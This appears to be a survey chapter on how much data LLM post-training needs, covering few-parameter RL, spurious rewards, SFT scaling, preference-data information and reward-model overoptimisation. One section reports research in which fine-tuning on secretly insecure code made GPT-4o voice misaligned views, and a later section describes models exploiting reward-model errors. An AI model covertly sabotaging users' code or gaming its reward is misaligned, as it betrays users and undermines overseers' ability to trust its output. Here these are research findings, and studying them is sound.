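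Morris and colleagues used a normal amount of reinforcement learning. Each run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 episodes. They repeated this for seven learning rates and three random seeds at each update size.

The 15-point gain also depends on a low starting score. In a second experiment, on harder problems, the untrained model's scores came from earlier work, which reported 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. On MATH500, which left more room for improvement, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 78.2%. Averaged over six tests, the gain from training 13 numbers was about two thirds of the gain from full training, and the gain from training 196 numbers was 87% of it.

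Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training a few parameters can change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. This agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they tested only mathematics and started from models that had already been post-trained.

### Narrow data, broad effects

A small training set can also change behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, for example, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

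Fine-tuning on the same flawed code did not produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code was not enough by itself to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program, and to have applied it elsewhere.

This is strong evidence that a small set can shift general behaviour, and it fits the idea that fine-tuning selects among patterns the model already has. It is also a reason not to judge post-training by how little data produces a visible change, since a developer needs the right change across a very wide range of requests. The number of distinct examples still mattered, as models trained on 500 were less misaligned than models trained on 6,000 for the same number of steps.

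### Measuring the change in bits

A thousand examples, 13 numbers and a three-example prompt are all small, but in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all into the length of a computer program. They define a task by the inputs that may come up, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is then

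C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program for grade-school mathematics would presumably be very long, because it must handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now suppose the program may use the weights θ of a pretrained model, and that the weights do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ

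The program may now only need to load the model and tell it how to answer. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a threshold for "small".

No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit. They write theirs in Python, don't count the standard libraries, and build them in three ways:

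- A data program contains training examples. When it runs, it fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. The examples are compressed with the model itself, so that a token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.1% costs about ten. Text that the model finds predictable is therefore cheap to include.
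- An adapter program contains trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model. By this count the 13 numbers of Morris and colleagues would take 208 bits, plus the code to apply them.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it expands and puts in front of every question.

The programs that adapt a base model can be very short. Without adaptation, the three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The best programs at such lengths are mostly prompts, and the Python script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. If this one is a prompt, its compressed text takes about 650 bits, the size of about 80 characters of plain text.

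Another 6.2 points required a program roughly 275 times as long. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, and even the longest programs tested did not improve on that substantially. Critics of the hypothesis point out that scores keep rising as fine-tuning sets grow. Both sides of this long-running dispute can be right about the same task, because a short program may be enough for a good score while a very good score needs much more information.

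Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The smaller SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) before its GSM8K score stopped rising. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved either model's scores. Post-training also raised the best scores, including SmolLM3's on GSM8K, which rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

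This suggests that one benefit of large-scale post-training is that the model performs well with a short prompt. The adaptation is already in its weights, so the user doesn't have to supply megabytes of examples or adapter weights first.

Program length doesn't measure how much training a model needs, though, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and not the work of finding it. They trained their GSM8K adapters on 395,000 examples, however few bits the finished adapters took up. Similarly, the 45 billion tokens used to post-train the Olmo 3 family may contain far less information than you would expect from their number, but nobody has shown how to find the useful part without processing most of the rest.

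The measurements are also only upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist, and the gap between base and post-trained models could partly reflect how hard good programs are to find. The researchers cannot measure C(T_δ), since that would require solving the task without a pretrained model, so they have to assume that the tasks are complex. The post-training data of both models included training material for GSM8K and for IFEval's type of instruction, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the sharp drop after post-training.

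### Random rewards

The one-example result looks less impressive beside results from random or incorrect rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its MATH500 score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 26.0 with one correctly labelled example, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 with random rewards. Most of the gain on this model and test therefore did not require information about which answers are right.

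*Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because good and bad attempts are equally likely to be rewarded. If the limit is 20% of the token's current probability in either direction, a token at 5% can rise only to 6% before clipping stops it. A token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping restrains only its fall. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to accompany correct answers.

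*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, that clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards.

A third explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. On a clean set of new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. If a model has memorised many of the test problems, almost any training that makes it finish its answers could raise its score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if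 the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and a real improvement in reasoning could produce the same pattern.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and describes it as unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. Contamination easily explains this result. But a general preference for code-style reasoning should have helped on new problems too, unless they were too hard. Contamination therefore probably accounts for a good part of the effect on MATH500, though not necessarily all of it.

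### Other models and better baselines

The gains from random rewards mostly failed to carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model benefited from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle. It argues that the effect depends on how well the model can already do the task, which would make Qwen's response to random rewards in mathematics an extreme case of a more general pattern.

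Training on one problem works as well as training on a thousand for some models only. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, but the full set of 1,209 problems did no better. For other models, the full set was clearly better. The general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem, 53.0% with 16 and 57.2% with 1,209. A model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 37.4% to 44.3% on the six-test average with one problem, and to 49.1% with the full set.

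The few-parameter results also depend on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide better evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen, because short programs greatly improved all three of their base models, none of which is a Qwen model.

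An untrained model's score also depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what a few examples in the prompt, or a request to reason step by step, would achieve without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Even the numerical precision of the saved weights matters a little. Wang and colleagues measured the same untrained 1.5B model at 36.0% in one format and 39.6% in another.

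For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the measured benefit of training depends heavily on the baseline. After training on the sail problem, the model scored 79.2% on MATH500. This was 28.2 points higher than the untrained model with a plain prompt and 20.0 higher than the untrained model with Qwen's four official examples, but only 3.8 higher than the untrained model with the solved sail problem in its prompt. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the trained model had a larger lead over the untrained model with the solved problem in its prompt, scoring 23.8% against 15.8%.

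## What does more fine-tuning data buy?

A hundred examples are often enough to teach a base model the format of a good answer. Thousands more make its answers correct more often, and scores on difficult mathematics and programming tests have kept rising with sets of up to two million examples. But the gain per example falls quickly, and it depends on whether the extra data add new problems, new subjects or more solutions to the same problems, or only repeat the same text.

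### Style settles early

Much of the evidence for LIMA came from judges choosing between chat responses. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, and multihop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to find another.

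They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the other copy scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time. Preference judgements can therefore favour a chatty wrong answer over a terse right one, though on multihop questions they matched the test scores.

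To find out what improved with more data, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell very little after the first 100 examples. Reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling at 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. Scores rose similarly on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the trend.

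### What a tenfold increase is worth

For every model and task, Raghavendra and colleagues fitted a power law

P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants. Multiplying D by ten multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting size. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so each tenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.35. For the same model on programming, a is 27.14 and b is 23.43, and the factor is only 1.10. These constants give the following scores:

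| Examples | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| 10,000 | 64.8% | 40.2% |

In mathematics, going from 100 to 1,000 examples raises the score by 12.5 points, or about 1.4 points per hundred added examples. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by another 16.8 points, but only 0.19 points per hundred, so a developer who pays for each example gets about seven eighths less improvement from each one.

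The curve cannot continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Even within the range tested it is a rough guide, because each fit is based on only about five dataset sizes. For multihop questions, the curve gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but the model trained on 1,000 examples for the comparison with LIMA scored 36%, on a test of only 100 questions. Larger datasets also meant more updates, since every run made three passes through its data. A run with 100 examples had 150 updates, and one with 7,500 had about 1,400. The curves therefore do not separate the effect of new examples from the effect of more updates.

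The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions using two datasets, Conifer and Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's are ordinary requests. On the fitted curves, 5,000 Conifer examples give a score of 64%, compared with 49% for 15,000 Dolly examples.

Larger models reached a given score with fewer examples. By the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B scores 53% in mathematics after 100 examples, while the 8B model would need about 2,500 to match it. In *Q&A 3*, a question session for his course on post-training, Lambert also says that bigger models tend to need less SFT data, or that much of it helps them little, and gives Tülu 3 405B as an example. He cautions that mid-training and SFT are now almost indistinguishable in some respects, because both introduce reasoning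 behaviour. A large model that seems to need little SFT may therefore have seen similar data in mid-training.

### From thousands of examples to millions

The 2024 experiments used at most 15,000 examples, with short answers. Developers of reasoning models have since used much larger sets, in which a stronger "teacher" model writes a long worked solution to each problem. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such a set. With their recipes, scores rose as the set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. They then used the best recipe to build a set of 1.2 million.

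The project's history shows how easily gains from other changes can be mistaken for gains from more data. Successive 7B models scored 12.7% on AIME 2025 after training on 17,000 examples, 25.3% after 114,000, 38.7% after about a million and 53.3% after 1.2 million. The last step added 14.6 points with only a fifth more data, so most of that gain presumably came from better questions and a better teacher. In one of the project's controlled comparisons, doubling the mathematics set from 31,600 to 63,200 examples raised the average mathematics score only from 64.8 to 65.6, which is within the measurement error.

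In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of increasing size, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Scores in mathematics and programming kept improving up to the largest dataset. They also recorded the number of distinct prompts and the number of responses per prompt separately, which most such studies don't do.

### More prompts or more responses

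Liu and colleagues raised scores both by adding prompts and by adding responses per prompt. Their first four sets had one response per prompt, so the sets grew only through new prompts. Adding 16,000 mathematics problems between the third and fourth sets raised the AIME 2024 score by 4 points and the AIME 2025 score by 2. The last two sets had similar prompts, but the final one had nearly twice as many responses to each, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

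To compare them, Liu and colleagues fitted the average score z to the number of prompts x and of responses per prompt y:

z = a × log₂ x + b × log₂ y + c

Liu and colleagues found a = 4.831 and b = 2.635, which suggests that new prompts are more valuable. They rescaled both logarithms to the same spread before fitting, so each coefficient gives the points gained per standard deviation of increase in the logarithm, not per doubling. The fit has three constants and only seven datasets, and prompts and responses increased together in several of those datasets. It is therefore modest evidence for preferring new prompts, though that preference makes intuitive sense.

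Guha and colleagues held the total at 31,600 examples and varied the number of responses per prompt. Using 16 responses per prompt left only about 2,000 distinct prompts, but their science sets did about as well with 16 responses as with one, averaging 36.2 against 35.0 after removing duplicate questions. In mathematics, four responses per prompt worked best and 16 came second. They chose 16 for the final set because a developer who runs out of good questions can always generate more answers with the teacher model.

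These results are compatible. Several different solutions to one problem can be as useful as several problems with one solution each, at least up to tens of thousands of examples, while new problems still help when the set is very large. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also supports using varied solutions. It used a mathematics dataset with an average of 23 solutions per problem, and SFT on all of them gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than either reinforcement learning alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT lost that advantage when it used one randomly chosen solution per problem. Training on several solutions per problem seems to widen the range of problems that the model can solve in at least one of its attempts.

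### More domains

Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of breadth while choosing the SFT data for Olmo 3. They took 100,000 examples of mathematics, programming and science, added as many as 100,000 from one other source at a time, and trained a separate model on each mixture, starting from an earlier Olmo checkpoint. HumanEval in the table is a programming test.

| SFT data | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | HumanEval |
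|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix of 100,000 | 74.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| Plus precise instructions | 74.5 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| Plus chat | 74.0 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| Plus safety | 74.2 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 |
| Plus verified problems and solutions | 82.0 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 39.6 |

The effect of adding data depended on its kind, not just its amount. MATH scores moved by less than a point except when the extra data included more problems with verified solutions, while instruction data almost doubled the IFEval score. Every source helped on at least one test, though HumanEval scores fell with three of the four additions. The final mix of over two million examples includes some data from each source, and part of that volume is needed to cover many kinds of request.

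Adding sources did not help when the new ones covered the same subject less well. Guha and colleagues built sets of 31,600 programming questions, drawn in equal shares from their best one, two, four, eight or 16 sources. The average score was 41.3 with two sources and 36.4 with 16. They had ranked the sources by performance beforehand, so each wider mix also had lower average quality. The experiment supports putting the quality of questions ahead of the number of sources, but the tests covered only mathematics, programming and science, so it does not show that a general assistant can do without variety.

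### More passes

Liu and colleagues found that repeating the data improved scores from the first pass to the fifth, with gains levelling off around the fifth or sixth, on both sets they examined. They suggest that some overfitting is useful for long solutions because of exposure bias. During SFT the model always predicts the next token of a correct solution, but when it answers a question it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. A model that has fitted its examples more closely may make fewer early mistakes that spoil the rest of the solution.

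Ettinger and colleagues made only two passes over the data, to avoid overfitting. They also found that further SFT of Olmo 3 on new solutions from Qwen 3 32B made the model worse, which they took as a sign that it was "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same solutions helped in DPO, where each was the preferred response, paired with a worse one. Guha and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a teacher's solutions must level off near the teacher's ability.

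### Teaching or bringing out

Rising scores don't show whether SFT teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues mostly for the latter, saying that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from a season of aerodynamic work than from the change of chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score his team raised from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

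Lambert rejects reading this as the superficial alignment hypothesis, though it sounds close. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but says those changes mostly show up in chat evaluations and don't always carry over to harder tasks. Post-training with different data can produce long chains of reasoning and higher scores on a wide range of difficult tests, which he doesn't consider superficial. He estimates that excellent SFT needs about a million prompts, as a rough industry norm.

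The main counterargument is that large SFT sets teach specific skills. Lambert cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset where scores kept rising as the number of examples grew to 14.3 million, but replies that most of the gain came early. He also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can reach much higher mathematics scores than SFT on millions of examples. This is good evidence that the ability was within the base model's reach, but weaker evidence that little training was needed, because the model makes many attempts at each reinforcement learning prompt.

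Raghavendra and colleagues tried to separate new knowledge from old by writing questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. They compared the base model with a copy that had already received SFT on multihop questions about other topics. Fine-tuning on the events raised scores on multihop questions about them from 12% to 37% for the base model and from 27% to 55% for the copy, so SFT can add facts that pretraining could not have supplied. The earlier SFT hardly changed the gain from this training, but it doubled the gain from placing the relevant event in the prompt, from 22 points to 44. It seems to have taught the copy a procedure for using information, whatever its source.

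Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both Raghavendra and Lambert that the superficial alignment hypothesis should be judged at a stated target score rather than at the model's best possible score. In the worked example above, reaching 48% in mathematics takes about 1,000 examples and reaching 65% takes about 10,000, so the hypothesis could hold at the first target and fail at the second.

This answers the objection but weakens the hypothesis. Without a fixed target or a fixed limit on program length, the hypothesis no longer predicts how much data is enough. Developers compete to reach the highest scores they can, and the information required grows fastest at those scores.

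### Why SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning

Developers can apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, but the model must succeed by chance before there is anything to reinforce. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, so about 85% of groups give no reward signal. If a modest amount of SFT raises the success rate to 20%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, so nearly every group gives a signal.

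SFT also changes what the model learns from the reward. Raghavendra, summarising his experiments on SFT and preference tuning, argues that a model that already has the right style can use the reward signal to improve its accuracy. It also doesn't have to move as far from the reference model, so it incurs a smaller KL penalty. Lambert describes SFT as a compute-efficient foundation for reinforcement learning on harder problems. Reinforcement learning can lower the probability of the model's own mistakes, which SFT on good examples can't do directly.

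When SFT and reinforcement learning have to share a fixed set of examples, the best split depends on the goal. *EvoLM* (2025) tested five ways of dividing 100,000 examples between them on a one-billion-parameter model. Giving more examples to SFT produced the best results on the kind of task in the training data, while giving more to reinforcement learning produced better results on other kinds.

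More SFT data still improves a model's results after reinforcement learning, but the gain is smaller. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two models, one trained on their fifth SFT set and the other on their larger seventh set. The model trained on the seventh set led by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points afterward.

However, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that the model with the best score after SFT was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. Extra passes over the same examples kept raising the SFT score but reduced what the model could gain from reinforcement learning. This need not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose stronger starting model had trained on more varied solutions. A lead from new data seems to survive reinforcement learning better than one from repetition, perhaps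 because heavy repetition makes the model's attempts so similar that they earn the same reward.

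## How many comparisons does preference tuning need?

A few thousand comparisons can teach a language model a simple style, such as writing cheerfully. Teaching a model to write good summaries has taken tens of thousands, and one early general assistant took more than 160,000. Beyond that, additional comparisons help much less. Reward models often become slightly more accurate each time the data double, but the language model tuned with them may improve little, and with some datasets, adding more comparisons eventually stops helping at all.

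### Early counts, from 700 to 162,000

Some of the early successes of preference tuning were in simulated robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better behaviour. They then fitted a reward model to these choices. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward for each task. Another robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour.

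Agents trained to play Atari games with 5,500 comparisons matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one run would cost about $25.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations, so each choice implies three pairwise comparisons. Training on 5,000 choices was enough for judges to prefer the tuned model to the original in 88% of cases when the goal was cheerful writing and 86% when it was vivid description. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 made almost no difference. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that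 a pretrained model can learn to recognise positive and negative text from very few labelled examples.

The number of choices needed depended on the target, even for style. In a separate experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier and tried to maximize its score. It took 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as reinforcement learning directly on that score.

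Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check. It is unclear whether the extra data helped, because on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60%.

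In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) got much better summaries of Reddit posts from 64,832 pairwise comparisons, about a third of the 180,000 pairs implied by the earlier 60,000 choices. They gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the improvement came from using larger models than in 2019, but the result also suggests that careful labelling can matter more than the number of labels.

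A general assistant needs comparisons for more than one goal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic collected 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, because a refusal can be harmless but useless, and a very helpful answer can be dangerous. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of comparison could judge both qualities.

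Simple style goals thus took far fewer comparisons than judgements of quality. The contrast is clearest in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, who used the same base model and method for both. Clearer labels can't explain the difference, because labellers choosing among four options agreed with the researchers less often on cheerful writing (38% of the time) than on Reddit summaries (46%). Random guessing would give 25%. A more plausible explanation is that cheerfulness is a single property that the pretrained model already represents well, whereas a good summary has to be accurate, complete and readable at once.

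### How much information a comparison carries

Labelling mistakes reduce the information in a comparison below its maximum of one bit. If a label is right with probability a, and either response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the information it gives about which response is truly better is

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

| Chance that the label is right | Information per label (bits) | Labels per bit |
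|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

Real labels may well be right only about three times in four. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). At 0.19 bits each, all 162,000 comparisons would contain about 31,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. This figure is rough because the agreement rate comes from about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative.

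A correct label is also of little use if the reward model could already predict it. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to A beating B, and let z be the difference between their scores. With the label coded as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, fitting the Bradley-Terry model pushes z up or down in proportion to the label minus p. If p is accurate, these pushes average out to zero, and their variance is

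p(1 − p)

This variance is the Fisher information, which measures how much one comparison narrows down z. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. To measure z with the same precision, a developer would need almost three times as many comparisons at 90% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

Close pairs are therefore the most informative per label, but each label is little better than a coin toss. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time. After n comparisons, the typical error in the measured percentage is √(0.25/n), which is 2.5 points when n is 400. It takes about 400 comparisons to tell this pair from an even one with reasonable confidence, and a preference of 52.5% would take about 1,600. Good models produce many such pairs. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. Developers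 can waste fewer comparisons by choosing which responses to compare, but the labels will still be noisy.

No developer measures each pair separately, of course, because a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this for a simple kind of reward model. They describe every response by d fixed numbers, such as the output of a pretrained network's last layers, and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training only has to estimate the weights θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

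‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. It also grows with d, which fits the early results if cheerfulness depends on fewer features of a response than the quality of a summary does. Real reward models are not linear in this way, and their developers usually train the whole network, so the formula describes the general trend and cannot predict how many comparisons a particular model needs.

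The error on the left gives most weight to differences that appear often in the comparisons and little weight to the rest. A reward model can therefore have a small error by this measure while badly misjudging a kind of response that rarely came up. Zhu and colleagues proved that in some cases, a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of true reward of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. A cautious version, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, does improve at the square-root rate.

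### Overoptimisation

The language model runs into the same problem when it trains against a reward model. It learns to produce whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an early reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labellers preferred the summaries of lightly optimised models to those of the starting model. Further optimisation made the summaries worse, an effect called overoptimisation, until people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

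Tracing the curve in detail takes more human labels than researchers can usually afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters, instead of people, to label up to 100,000 comparisons. They called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed.

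They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how fast true quality rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. If a better reward model halves β to 0.1, the gain at d = 2.5 rises to 1.875, and the peak moves to d = 5, with a gain of 2.5. Reaching this peak means moving further from the starting model, as doubling d quadruples the KL divergence.

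Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above the mean is then, on average, only one point better than the mean, because the error accounts for the other point. Gao and colleagues note that this kind of noise slows the true improvement but can't reverse it. The fall after the peak must have another cause, such as unusual responses on which the proxy makes different errors than it does on ordinary ones.

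More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold reward unchanged, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In SFT on long worked solutions, by contrast, several passes over the same examples helped. The threshold of 2,000 may not hold elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models need just as many comparisons to do noticeably better than chance, but they mention that other internal findings at OpenAI contradicted this.

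Methods that do without a separate reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

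### What larger preference sets add

Early evidence from human labels suggested that reward models improve slowly and steadily with more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, or a little over 3% across the whole range. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8%. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with some irregularities.

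Later results were less consistent. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most datasets and tasks, a larger training set did not improve the reward model. On RewardBench, a broad test that may differ from the training data, more data sometimes made it worse. But the paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples. It attributes the difference to the composition of the datasets. This is plausible, because new comparisons can't help much if they repeat what earlier ones contain or reflect preferences that the test doesn't measure.

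The tuned language model may gain even less from additional comparisons than the reward model does. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou and colleagues, 2024) as finding only insignificant gains even from a substantial increase in preference data. Asghari and colleagues ask whether this is a limit of preference tuning itself or of current methods. In their experiments, offline RLHF with 200,000 simulated comparisons did no better than a method that chose its comparisons during training and used fewer than 20,000. The small gains that Hou and colleagues reported may therefore be partly due to how developers collect comparisons.

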